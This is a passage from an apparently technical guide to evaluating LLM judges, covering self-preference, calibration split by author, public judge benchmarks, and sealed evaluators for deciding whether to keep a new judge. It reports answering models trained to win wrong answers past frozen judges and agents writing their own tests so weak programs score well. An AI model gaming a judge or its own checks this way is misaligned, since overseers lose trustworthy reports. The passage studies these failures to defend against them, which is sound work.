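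*J-Zero* also checked its training labels by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two answers in each pair in both orders, excluding ties. In the first round, Claude agreed with the labels on 87.9% of the role pairs but only 21.1% of the amplification pairs, because the Solver wasn't yet good enough at the smaller tasks for splitting a task up to help. The judge trained on equal numbers of each kind, so only about 54.5% of its first-round labels were right by this check, close to the 50% expected by chance.

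The amplification pairs passed 50% in round 4 and later reached 70–80%. The role pairs fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder for both models. A team copying the method could leave out the amplification pairs until an outside check shows that more than half are right. Opus is also a model with tastes, so people should label some of the pairs too.

Labels from this method can be correct and still reflect some of the judge's taste. The Solver trains to get high scores from the judge, so its answers should gradually take on whatever the judge likes. Role pairs then teach the judge to prefer those answers to the Challenger's. Similarly, if combined answers tend to be longer or more carefully organised, the judge can learn to reward length or organisation.

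The benefit to the Solver is easier to verify. With a frozen judge, the Solver stopped improving after about three rounds and finished 1.66 points lower on tasks with checkable results. It finished 4.44 points lower on open-ended tasks, but other model judges graded those.

### Answers optimised against a frozen judge

Testers can only build pairs around weaknesses they have thought of. A harder test is to freeze a copy of the judge and train another model to write answers that the copy scores highly. If the judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer, the other model will tend to learn to produce them.

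Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did this with school mathematics problems. The judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and its probability that the solution was right became the reward. Before and after 150 training steps, the answering model solved 200 held-out problems. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the results were:

| Source of the reward | Share of answers the judge accepted | Share of answers that were right |
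|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B judge | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Known correct answers | no judge | 0.33 → 0.32 |

With the 3B judge, 91% of the final answers passed and 25% were right, so at least 66% were wrong but accepted. The judge therefore accepted at least 88% of the wrong answers. Before training, the same calculation gives a minimum of 36%.

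The last row is a control for whether a model failed to improve because the judge gave bad rewards or because the model couldn't learn from this amount of training. Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the known answers and tested the trained models on 500 problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), although none of the judges had produced a clear gain, so the judges' rewards were at fault for that model. The 0.5-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve under the judges may have had nothing to do with them.

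The 0.5B model's accuracy held steady when the known answers supplied the reward, so training alone doesn't explain the falls in accuracy under the AI judges. The falls under the two smallest judges are far too large to be sampling error. The drop from 0.33 to 0.25 under the 3B judge is less certain, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.03.

A team watching only the training log could have missed the problem, because under the 3B judge the share of correct answers sampled during training rose from 0.24 to 0.39. Wang found that after 50 steps, accuracy on the held-out problems had risen by 13 points when the model sampled its words at random, but by only 0.4 points when it always chose the most probable word. Training had mostly made the random samples more like the answers the model gave when choosing the most probable words, which is the sharpening described in the earlier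 discussion of familiar text.

The accepted wrong answers were ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 8 and Quincy draws 28. Every step is correct until the last, which gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored this solution 0.82. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the most common first error was a wrong plan (127), followed by an arithmetic slip (54). In most of the tests, accepted wrong answers were shorter than rejected ones, so pairs built around length wouldn't have exposed this weakness.

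Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were generally harder to fool. Across 12 combinations of judge and answering model, the correlation between this ability and how far the judge was eventually fooled was −0.69 (95% interval: −0.94 to −0.14). The larger judge in each model family also did better than the smaller one, but size was a poor guide across families. The 7B and 8B judges from Qwen, Llama and OLMo ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the 0.5B model's wrong answers.

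To compare two checkpoints, a team should train fresh copies of the same answering model against each, with the same number of steps and several random seeds. Reusing wrong answers optimised against the old checkpoint would favour the new one, for the same reason that filtering with the old judge does. In Wang's study, wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge more than ordinary wrong answers did, though those optimised against larger Qwen judges partly worked on it. The test doesn't take much compute at this scale, since the whole study used about 67 GPU hours.

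A judge that becomes easier to fool has got worse, but taste drift may not be the cause. To check, the team can run the test with two answering models of similar ability, one from the judge's own family and one from another. If the new checkpoint is easier to fool than the old one only when the answers come from its own family's model, that suggests a growing taste for its family's writing.

### Measuring calibration

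Checking a judge's confidence can reveal a bias that its accuracy doesn't show. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Testers can ask the judge for its confidence or use the probability the model assigns to its verdict.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. For $N$ verdicts with confidence $f_i$, and with $o_i$ equal to 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one,

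$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) notes that the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule. This means that a judge gets its best (lowest) expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

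Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$. A judge can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. If it tosses a coin and reports 50% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but its Brier score is 0.25. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) recommends looking at both for this reason, since the Brier score also penalises a failure to separate right from wrong.

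### Splitting calibration by author

Neither score necessarily shows whether a judge favors its own answers. Suppose two checkpoints grade the same 200 pairs, and the judge's own answer is better in half of them. Both checkpoints report 80% confidence in every verdict.

| Judge (invented numbers) | Right when choosing its own answer | Right when choosing the rival's | Right overall | ECE | Brier |
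|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| New checkpoint | 90 of 120 (75%) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |

Accuracy, ECE and the Brier score are all unchanged, but the new checkpoint wrongly chooses its own answer 30 times instead of 20, each time with 80% confidence. It is overconfident by 5 points when it chooses its own answer and underconfident by 7.5 when it chooses the rival's. These errors cancel in the ECE because they fall in the same bin. The Brier score is 0.19 for verdicts in favour of its own answers and 0.115 for the others when the two groups are scored separately.

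The split has to be by who wrote the chosen answer, not by whether the verdict was right. Even the old checkpoint, which is perfectly calibrated, reports 80% confidence in verdicts that turn out to be wrong. Any confident judge would appear overconfident if we looked only at its mistakes.

With 120 verdicts in favour of its own answers, the new checkpoint's 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 5-point gap could be chance. The team would need about 300 such verdicts for the gap to reach two standard errors. ECE also tends to be higher in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated judge has 20 verdicts in a bin at 80% confidence, its accuracy there will differ from its confidence by about 7 points on average, and with 10 verdicts by about 10 points. Splitting a test set by author can therefore raise ECE even when nothing is wrong. The difference between average confidence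 and accuracy doesn't have this upward bias, and it shows whether the judge is overconfident or underconfident.

### What is known about judges' confidence

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models as judges and found that most were overconfident when they reported high confidence.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it, even when the answer is identical. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open-weight models how likely each option in a multiple-choice question was to be correct. They presented the option either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the option appeared as the model's own reply, depending on how they asked. The gap varied widely between models. When they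 asked for a percentage, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B.

Because the answer stays the same, a team can run this test on two checkpoints without gold labels. If moving an answer into the judge's own reply raises confidence by 5 points for the old checkpoint and 15 for the new one, the new one is more biased toward answers presented as its own. For ordinary grading, both answers should be in the user's message so neither gets this advantage.

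A model's confidence in answers it actually wrote is harder to interpret, and models don't always favour their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models estimated whether code changes would work. GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own changes than for another family's, while Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's changes than for its own. Both were overconfident whichever model had written the code, so self-preference couldn't be the main cause.

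Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration, either. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. On average, this training raised accuracy on the same kind of question by 3.7 points but raised ECE by 13.1. In Mahbub and Feng's tests, DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge overall than Llama-4-Scout, yet it overestimated how often its own answers beat those of other models.

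### Why one correction for all scores isn't enough

The usual way to repair calibration is to fit a curve that converts each reported confidence into the accuracy observed at that level. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a curve fitted on one kind of task works on another. A judge's bias for or against particular authors is a problem even on the same task, because the curve applies the same correction to equal confidences, regardless of who wrote the text.

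In the example above, when the new checkpoint reports 80% confidence, it is right 75% of the time if it favours its own answer and 87.5% of the time if it favours the rival's. A single calibration curve can't correct both. It leaves 80% unchanged because that is correct on average, and lowering it to 75% would fix the verdicts in favour of the judge's own answers but widen the error on the others from 7.5 to 12.5 points.

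Calibrating scores with a single rising curve also can't change which answer wins. If a judge adds half a point to its own answer, bringing it to 7.4 against 7.2 for a better rival, any such curve will still score its own answer higher, so the judge's earned and unearned rates stay the same.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) estimates confidence from the judge's internal activations, which carry more information than its score. It does this with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to minimise the Brier score. The probe could in principle learn a different correction for each author, but it would need enough labelled examples of the judge's own wrong answers, and its calibration would still have to be checked separately for each author.

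Any correction can also go out of date when the answers change. Wang calibrated the judges' scores on answers from before training, but the answering models still learned to get high scores for wrong solutions. A team that keeps training its answering model therefore has to recheck calibration on the newest answers.

With enough gold labels, the team can fit one calibration curve for the judge's own answers and another for all other answers. This can correct the scores the team reports when comparing its model with others, but it won't correct the self-rewarding loop. The judge wrote all the candidates in that loop, so they get the same curve and keep the same order, and the next checkpoint trains on the same pairs as it would without the correction.

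## Benchmarks that test judges

A meta-evaluation benchmark is a ready-made test for judges. It contains questions, two or more answers to each, and gold labels. A judge's score is usually its raw agreement with those labels. With a public benchmark, a team doesn't have to collect its own labels, and different teams can compare their judges on the same items.

A judge's rising benchmark score can mean better grading or drift toward its own taste, depending on where the labels came from and who wrote the answers. No public benchmark contains answers from a team's own new checkpoint.

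### Where the labels come from

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, covers chat, reasoning and safety. It has 2,985 pairs of responses, many of them from older datasets. Some pairs contain a working program and a buggy one, while many of the chat labels come from earlier comparisons that people then checked.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 new questions, about 70% of them from real users' unpublished chats. On most questions the judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The source of the labels depends on the subject. A program checks whether answers follow instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and people checked every mathematics item.

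For factual questions, GPT-4o decided which answers were accurate. The team then dropped about 30% of the questions because Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed. On the remaining questions, a judge is therefore marked correct when it makes the same mistake as both models.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used known answers and test programs to determine which answers were right. They had GPT-4o answer each hard question several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They made another 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

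*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which uses both known answers and human votes. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a judge that has learned human preferences.) The correctness part has 2,555 questions, each with 32 answers from a single model. The preference part has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Each label is one person's vote, so the human ceiling is well below 100%.

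Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected fewer human labels but took more care over each. Five models answered 243 instructions in seven languages. Annotators compared the answers in pairs on five criteria, including truthfulness and overall quality, and explained each choice. Only one annotator labelled each pair, and the team then reviewed the label, so the human ceiling is unknown.

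*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of conversations built without human labels. GPT-5.5 wrote two conversations about the same document and planted a flaw in one turn of one of them, such as evading a question or contradicting an earlier reply. It also checked that the flaw was present and that nothing else was wrong. A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The team examined 120 pairs at random and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among the pairs that judges found hardest. They removed those 17 and then the hardest 5% of the rest.

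| Benchmark | Size | Source of gold labels | Who wrote the answers | Same author within a pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Older datasets, with human checks | Mixed | Varies |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 questions | Programs, people and models | 20 models and some people | Always for precise instructions, otherwise mixed |
| JudgeBench | 350 + 270 pairs | Known answers, test programs | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Always |
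| PPE, correctness | 2,555 questions, 32 answers each | Known answers, test programs | Four models | Always |
| PPE, preference | 16,038 pairs | One vote per pair | 20 models | No |
| PRIMEAPE | 2,205 pairs | One annotator per pair, then review | Five models per instruction | No |
| RankJudge | 652 pairs | The model that planted the flaw | GPT-5.5 | Always |

PRIMEAPE and the preference part of PPE are the easiest to break down by answering model, because they compare different models' answers and record which model wrote each one. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 pairings of a judge with a related model. In nine of them, the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points more than annotators and unrelated judges did. But model family alone predicted this bias poorly. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0.

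Reward models can have the same bias, although they don't write answers themselves. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight chat models to 977 questions. The reward models ranked answers from the chat model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models did. This held for two sets of training data.

### Scores near the ceiling

Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, published scores in October for several small open judges. The two strongest were a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, and a chat model, Qwen3-32B:

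| Accuracy (%) | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Qwen3-32B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.6 | 86.8 | 50 |
| RewardBench 2, without the Ties questions | 87.6 | 73.2 | 25 |
| JudgeBench | 76.4 | 61.5 | 50 |

Scores on RewardBench are close to the maximum. An error rate of 2.4% is about 70 of its 2,985 pairs, and some of those labels are probably wrong. A gain of half a point would mean that about 15 more verdicts match the labels.

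RewardBench 2 leaves more room for scores to improve, but not in every subject. The leading Skywork model in the 2025 paper scored 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. A team comparing two strong checkpoints should look at the subjects separately, because the average includes some where scores are already near the maximum.

Small judges can still improve a lot on JudgeBench, but frontier models probably have much less left to gain. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, scored 80.9% when it reasoned at length and got all 42 programming pairs right. With less reasoning, it scored 70.6%. Nandakishore's test limited Qwen3-32B to 64 tokens per reply, which may explain part of its low score.

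The scoring rules also differ. Tan and colleagues mark a judge wrong if its verdict changes when the two answers are swapped, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%, while Nandakishore tested Qwen3-32B with the answers in one order only.

On PRIMEAPE, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 68.8% accuracy, while a baseline that always picks the most common label for each language and quality being judged reached 66.0%. That label is often a tie. For example, 94.6% of the safety labels are ties. A new checkpoint could therefore gain accuracy just by declaring more ties. Mikhailov and colleagues also report macro-F1, which weights "A", "B" and "tie" equally. On macro-F1, Gemini leads the baseline by much more, 49.4 to 28.3.

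RankJudge gives ratings instead of accuracies. It rates judges and pairs on one scale, as if each judge played a chess match against each pair. A judge rated $R_j$ gets a pair rated $R_q$ right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_q-R_j)/400}}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with a rating of 1959, followed by GPT-5.5 at 1867 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 1510. Under the rating formula, their chances of judging a pair rated 1500 correctly are 93%, 89% and 51%. But the benchmark drops every pair on which all judges get the same result, then removes the hardest 5%, and repeats both steps whenever the set of judges changes. A team comparing two checkpoints should therefore keep the list of pairs fixed and report the share each checkpoint gets right.

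### When one model wrote both answers

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from pairs of answers written by the same model so that judges couldn't use differences in style to guess which was right, and so that self-preference wouldn't affect the scores. But this means a judge could always pick its own answers over a rival's and still get a perfect score.

Authorship still affects the scores, because a judge may find its own pairs unusually hard:

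| Judge's accuracy (%) | Pairs by GPT-4o | Pairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 |

Suppose Claude's pairs are harder than GPT-4o's by $d$ points for any judge, and that judging its own pairs costs either model $h$ points. Moving from GPT-4o's pairs to Claude's then changes the two judges' scores by

$$-d-h=-19.5 \quad\text{(Claude)}, \qquad -d+h=-2.7 \quad\text{(GPT-4o)}$$

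so $d$ is 11.1 and $h$ is 8.4, with a standard error of about 3 points for $h$. This handicap isn't surprising, since the pairs come from questions on which their author is unreliable. It does mean that a team switching from an unrelated judge to one based on GPT-4o could see a lower score even if the new judge was just as good.

In RankJudge, the model that writes the conversations seems to have an advantage instead. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write them, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh among 21 judges and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 hardly changed. This may be because the flaws in these conversations are deliberate, so each one reflects what the model that wrote it treats as evasive or disorganised.

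GPT-5.5's fall could be partly noise, because the version by Opus had only 107 usable pairs and only 93 points separate third place from ninth in the main ranking. Opus's rise of eight places is harder to attribute to noise. Tang and colleagues call the effect self-preference, although no judge was choosing between its own conversation and another model's. A team that switches to a judge related to GPT-5.5 could still see a higher RankJudge score, even if the new judge is no better at grading other models' text.

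### Leaked items and selected checkpoints

Once a benchmark is public, its items can end up in training data. Tan and colleagues suspected this of RewardBench's reasoning questions because developers often train reward models on the dataset that supplied some of the questions. The best model they cite had scored 97% on that section. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

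New questions offer protection only for a while. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses JudgeBench, PPE and RewardBench 2, which have been public for one to two years. Researchers also develop new methods on these items. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 500 questions from RewardBench 2 to develop written grading advice for judges and tested it on the other 1,263. The split is proper for the paper, but a team that adopts the advice should leave those 500 questions out of its own test.

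A team can check for leakage by making new items the same way the benchmark's were made. It can apply JudgeBench's method to any questions with an answer key, add new votes to PPE, or generate new RankJudge conversations from its own documents. If a new checkpoint gains 8 points on the public items but only 2 on equally difficult new ones, most of its apparent progress probably comes from having seen the public items or similar ones.

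When a checkpoint is selected for its high score on any test set, part of its lead is luck, sometimes several points. Suppose twenty checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 75% on pairs like JudgeBench's. With 350 pairs, each score has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the scores were independent, the best of the twenty would be about 1.87 standard errors too high on average, or about 79%. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best score would still be about 3 points too high on average.

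A prompt chosen for its results also needs a final score on items that played no part in the choice. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts and chose one per language using the same comparisons on which they then reported results, which they list as a limitation. The choice of prompt can affect which judge ranks first. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and quality.

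### Whether a higher score makes a better training judge

Frick and colleagues tested whether a judge's benchmark scores predict how good a model becomes after training with that judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 questions. Nine reward models each scored the answers, and the team used each set of scores to train a separate copy of Llama by direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in comparisons that included the nine trained copies.

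Five of the copies ended up with higher ratings than the original Llama and four with slightly lower ones. The best overall correlation between benchmark results and these ratings was 0.77, and the most useful measure was accuracy on PPE's preference pairs. RewardBench results correlated negatively with the ratings.

The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. It was also among the best results from dozens of combinations of measure and subject. The preference labels and the final ratings both come from visitors to the same website, so any style those visitors favor would raise the correlation. The team had picked most of the nine models for their high RewardBench scores, which leaves little variation for RewardBench to explain.

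Two other findings help with comparing checkpoints. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 answering models was almost unrelated to the quality of the model it trained, so judging each pair correctly matters more than ranking the models correctly. A reward model's score in its weakest subjects also tended to predict the trained model's quality better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the model in training can exploit a weakness in any subject.

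Malik and colleagues tested two uses of a judge. In best-of-16 sampling, a model writes 16 answers and the judge picks one, with no training. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small chat model, by reinforcement learning. Before training, the chat model averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests.

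| Reward models used for training | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Trained model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on similar questions | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately or otherwise poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained on different questions | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

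The benchmark could identify a bad judge but could not rank the decent ones. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced almost no improvement. Their lineage split from the answering model's only after pretraining, since Tulu and Llama Instruct both come from the same pretrained Llama. Among the nine models in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and result, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

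This complicates the case against judges that resemble the model they grade, because such judges trained better models here. But each reward model stayed frozen throughout a single training run, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the judge and the answering model change together over many rounds. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which may have hidden some failures late in training.

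Wang's later judge-hacking experiments, described above, suggest that a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters in training, though with many exceptions. A judge that will be used to train other models therefore needs a trial training run like Wang's as well as a benchmark score.

### Adding the judge's own answers

A team can turn a benchmark with an answer key into a test for drift:

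1. Take the questions and the key from a source such as PPE's correctness part, and set aside any that the training loop may have used.
2. Have the old checkpoint, the new checkpoint and at least two unrelated models answer each question. Sampling up to 32 answers, as PPE does, will often produce a wrong one even from a strong model.
3. Mark every answer with the original key or test program, and remove any text that names its author.
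4. For each checkpoint's answers, build pairs in which its answer is right and an unrelated model's is wrong, and pairs in which its answer is wrong and the other model's is right. Use at most one pair of each kind per question, so that a few questions don't dominate.
5. Build a third set in which two unrelated models wrote the answers.
6. Have both checkpoints grade all the pairs in both orders, and report accuracy separately for each kind of pair.

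The key still supplies the gold labels, so no model's taste affects them. The results might look like this:

| Accuracy in % (invented numbers) | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark pairs | 75 | 80 |
| Both answers from unrelated models | 75 | 80 |
| Own answer right, other answer wrong | 80 | 91 |
| Own answer wrong, other answer right | 70 | 60 |

The original benchmark would have shown that the new checkpoint is better at grading other models' answers, but not that it now picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time, up from 30%. Average accuracy over the two kinds of pair that include the judge's own answers has barely changed, from 75% to 75.5%. Replacing each of the judge's wrong answers with a matched control answer would show whether the extra errors are specific to the judge's own writing.

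Benchmarks with human preference labels cost more to adapt, because the old labels don't cover the new pairs. Adding one checkpoint's answer to each of PRIMEAPE's 243 instructions would create 1,215 new pairs. At the project's average of 12 minutes per pair and $25 an hour, labelling them once would take 243 hours and cost about $6,100.

To adapt RankJudge, the team can have the judge's model and an unrelated model each write a sound and a flawed conversation about every document, then pair one model's sound conversation with the other's flawed one. The conversation with the planted flaw is still labeled as the worse one, but people should check a sample, because one model's sound conversation may be worse than the other's flawed one for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

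## Deciding whether to keep the new judge: a worked audit

Judges A and B, the two possible successors from the discussion of self-preference, each agree with the gold labels on 79% of an ordinary test set, up from 77% for the old judge. To choose between them, a team needs more measurements, taken on pairs that the training loop could not influence.

### Why the evidence has to come from outside the loop

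Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models write programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both its program and the tests for it. All 35 final programs (seven models, five games each) scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 did worse than random play. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because a model that writes both the program and its tests can make the same mistaken assumptions in both.

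Guo and colleagues then added a hidden check, which compared each new program with the current one and gave the model only an "accept" or "reject". On the game Breakout, this raised the average final score for all six models. Showing the models the check's numerical scores made the results worse for five of them and left the sixth unchanged. But scores varied a lot between runs, and part of the benefit came from being able to return to the earlier program. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of attempts, the average score was 7.7 with no check, 13.9 with a check that used the model's own tests and restored the old program after a failure, and 15.4 with the hidden check.

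Better analysis of the inside evidence can't fully solve the problem. Let $a$ be the chance of rejecting a good update and $b$ the chance of accepting a bad one. Let $D$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that good and bad updates give to any one observation inside the loop. Then

$$a + b \ge 1 - D$$

If good and bad updates look similar from inside, so that $D$ is 0.3, the two error rates sum to at least 70% under any decision rule.

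### SealedLoop

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, built a framework called SealedLoop around an evaluator that the training loop can't see. They tested it on robot and driving policies (a policy is the trained model that controls the machine), so using it for language judges is an extension. Each round has four steps:

1. **Seal:** Fix the hidden test conditions, the scoring method and the rule for drawing conditions.
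2. **Improve:** Let the loop train a new policy with its own judge.
3. **Decide:** Run the old and new policies on the same hidden conditions until a statistical test accepts the new one, rejects it or runs out of budget.
4. **Reveal:** Keep the new policy if the test accepted it, and otherwise restore the old one. The loop learns only the outcome.

A loop can report a false gain for two reasons. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the gain according to the loop's judge, $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ the true gain on the loop's own data, and $\Delta$ the true gain on the sealed conditions. Then

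$$\hat\Delta-\Delta = \underbrace{(\hat\Delta-\Delta_{\text{in}})}_{\text{judge error}} + \underbrace{(\Delta_{\text{in}}-\Delta)}_{\text{transfer gap}}$$

If the loop reports a gain of 6 points, but the true gain on its own data is 4 and the sealed result is a loss of 1, then the reported gain is 7 points above the sealed result. Judge error accounts for 2 of those points, and the other 5 arise because the true gain didn't transfer to the sealed data. A better judge inside the loop can remove only the 2 points of judge error.

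Judge error was the problem in the robot experiments, where an arm had to put groceries in a basket and a classifier judged success from the final camera images. In one round, the classifier counted 65 of 196 failures as successes, including some where the gripper still held the can at the basket's edge. Over 45 rounds, it kept one worse policy and discarded three better ones.

The driving policies trained on data from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the sealed evaluator tested them in Boston. In 15 control rounds that started from a published model, the new policies gained about 0.05 on the loop's own evaluation frames, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lost 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. Even with an error-free judge scoring the loop's frames, the statistical test would have kept 8 of these 15 policies, although they did worse in Boston. The size of this problem depends on the starting point,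 since an error-free judge would have kept none of the 45 policies in the main driving runs. About 70% of the drop already appeared on unseen drives in the training cities, so the change of city wasn't the main cause.

Huang and colleagues also ran the sealed test on 76 pairs of driving policies whose true difference they knew from the whole Boston pool. It accepted 11 of the 12 real gains, none of the 59 losses and none of the five near-ties. Even if the 59 losses were independent, a test that wrongly accepts up to about 5% of losses could have accepted none of them.

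This caution also means discarding some real improvements. In another driving loop, where real gains were expected, the starting policy scored 0.638. The final score was 0.674 using the sealed test to choose which candidates to keep, 0.649 using the loop's own critic, and 0.689 using true scores on the loop's own frames. The sealed test accepted all 11 of the large first-step gains. Most of the 21 later candidates were slightly better, but the test left all 21 undecided, and SealedLoop discards undecided candidates.

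To apply the method to a judge, a team would replace the policy with a judge checkpoint, the driving conditions with gold-labelled pairs, and the driving score with the share of correct verdicts. A transfer gap would mean that the judge really improved on the pairs inside the loop, but not on new questions or other models' answers. However, the simulators supplied true scores, while essays need human labels. Sealing those labels doesn't correct the raters' mistakes.

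*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of replacing a language judge. Its system searches for better agents and evaluators together. One evaluator stays frozen for a period, and a challenger replaces it only if it scores higher on labelled examples. The score is a cautious estimate that penalises small samples. The coding runs use the fifth percentile, where an evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples scores about 0.53 and one that is right on 80 of 100 scores about 0.73.

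After a replacement, the system deletes every result that depended on the old evaluator, which is worth copying because scores from two judges aren't comparable. Iacob and colleagues also reward new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. They report that the resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and AI work. But the same reward could teach a reviewer to distrust machine-written text in general, so a team that uses it should also include good AI-written papers.

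### How a sequential test allows repeated looks

Li got so many false alarms from repeating an ordinary significance test because it is designed to be run once, on a sample size chosen in advance. When Huang and colleagues simulated comparisons with no real gain, an ordinary bootstrap test repeated after every ten driving logs accepted 5.9% of them as gains, instead of the intended 2.5%.

A sequential test avoids this by treating the evidence as winnings from a bet. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes evidence against a claim as the winnings of someone who bets against it in a game that is fair if the claim is true. Here the claim is that the new judge is no better than the old one. The team starts with an imaginary $1 and goes through the pairs where the judges disagree, in random order. Before seeing each gold label, it bets a fifth of its money on the new judge. The money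 is multiplied by 1.2 if the new judge is right and by 0.8 if the old one is.

If the judges are equally good, the expected amount stays at $1, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the total after every label and stop when it reaches $20. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies such tests to the evaluation of language models, gives the general rule that stopping when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$ keeps the chance of ever making a false rejection to at most $\alpha$.

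In the earlier example of McNemar's test, the new judge alone was right on 90 pairs and the old one alone on 60. The bet would end at

$$1.2^{90}\times 0.8^{60}\approx 20.5$$

which only just passes the threshold, although the ordinary test put the chance of so large a difference at 1.4%. That is the price of being allowed to stop early. If a team knows its budget and will look only once, an ordinary test needs fewer labels. On the driving pairs, a single look at 50 logs found 10.8 of the 12 real gains on average with 22% of the data, while the sequential test found 11.2 with 53%.

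The guarantee holds only if the team draws the pairs independently of the new judge, which is another reason to seal them. It covers one decision at a time, so a team that makes 20 such decisions at a 5% error rate should expect up to one mistake. Because the test tends to stop after a lucky run, the gain measured at that point is usually too large.

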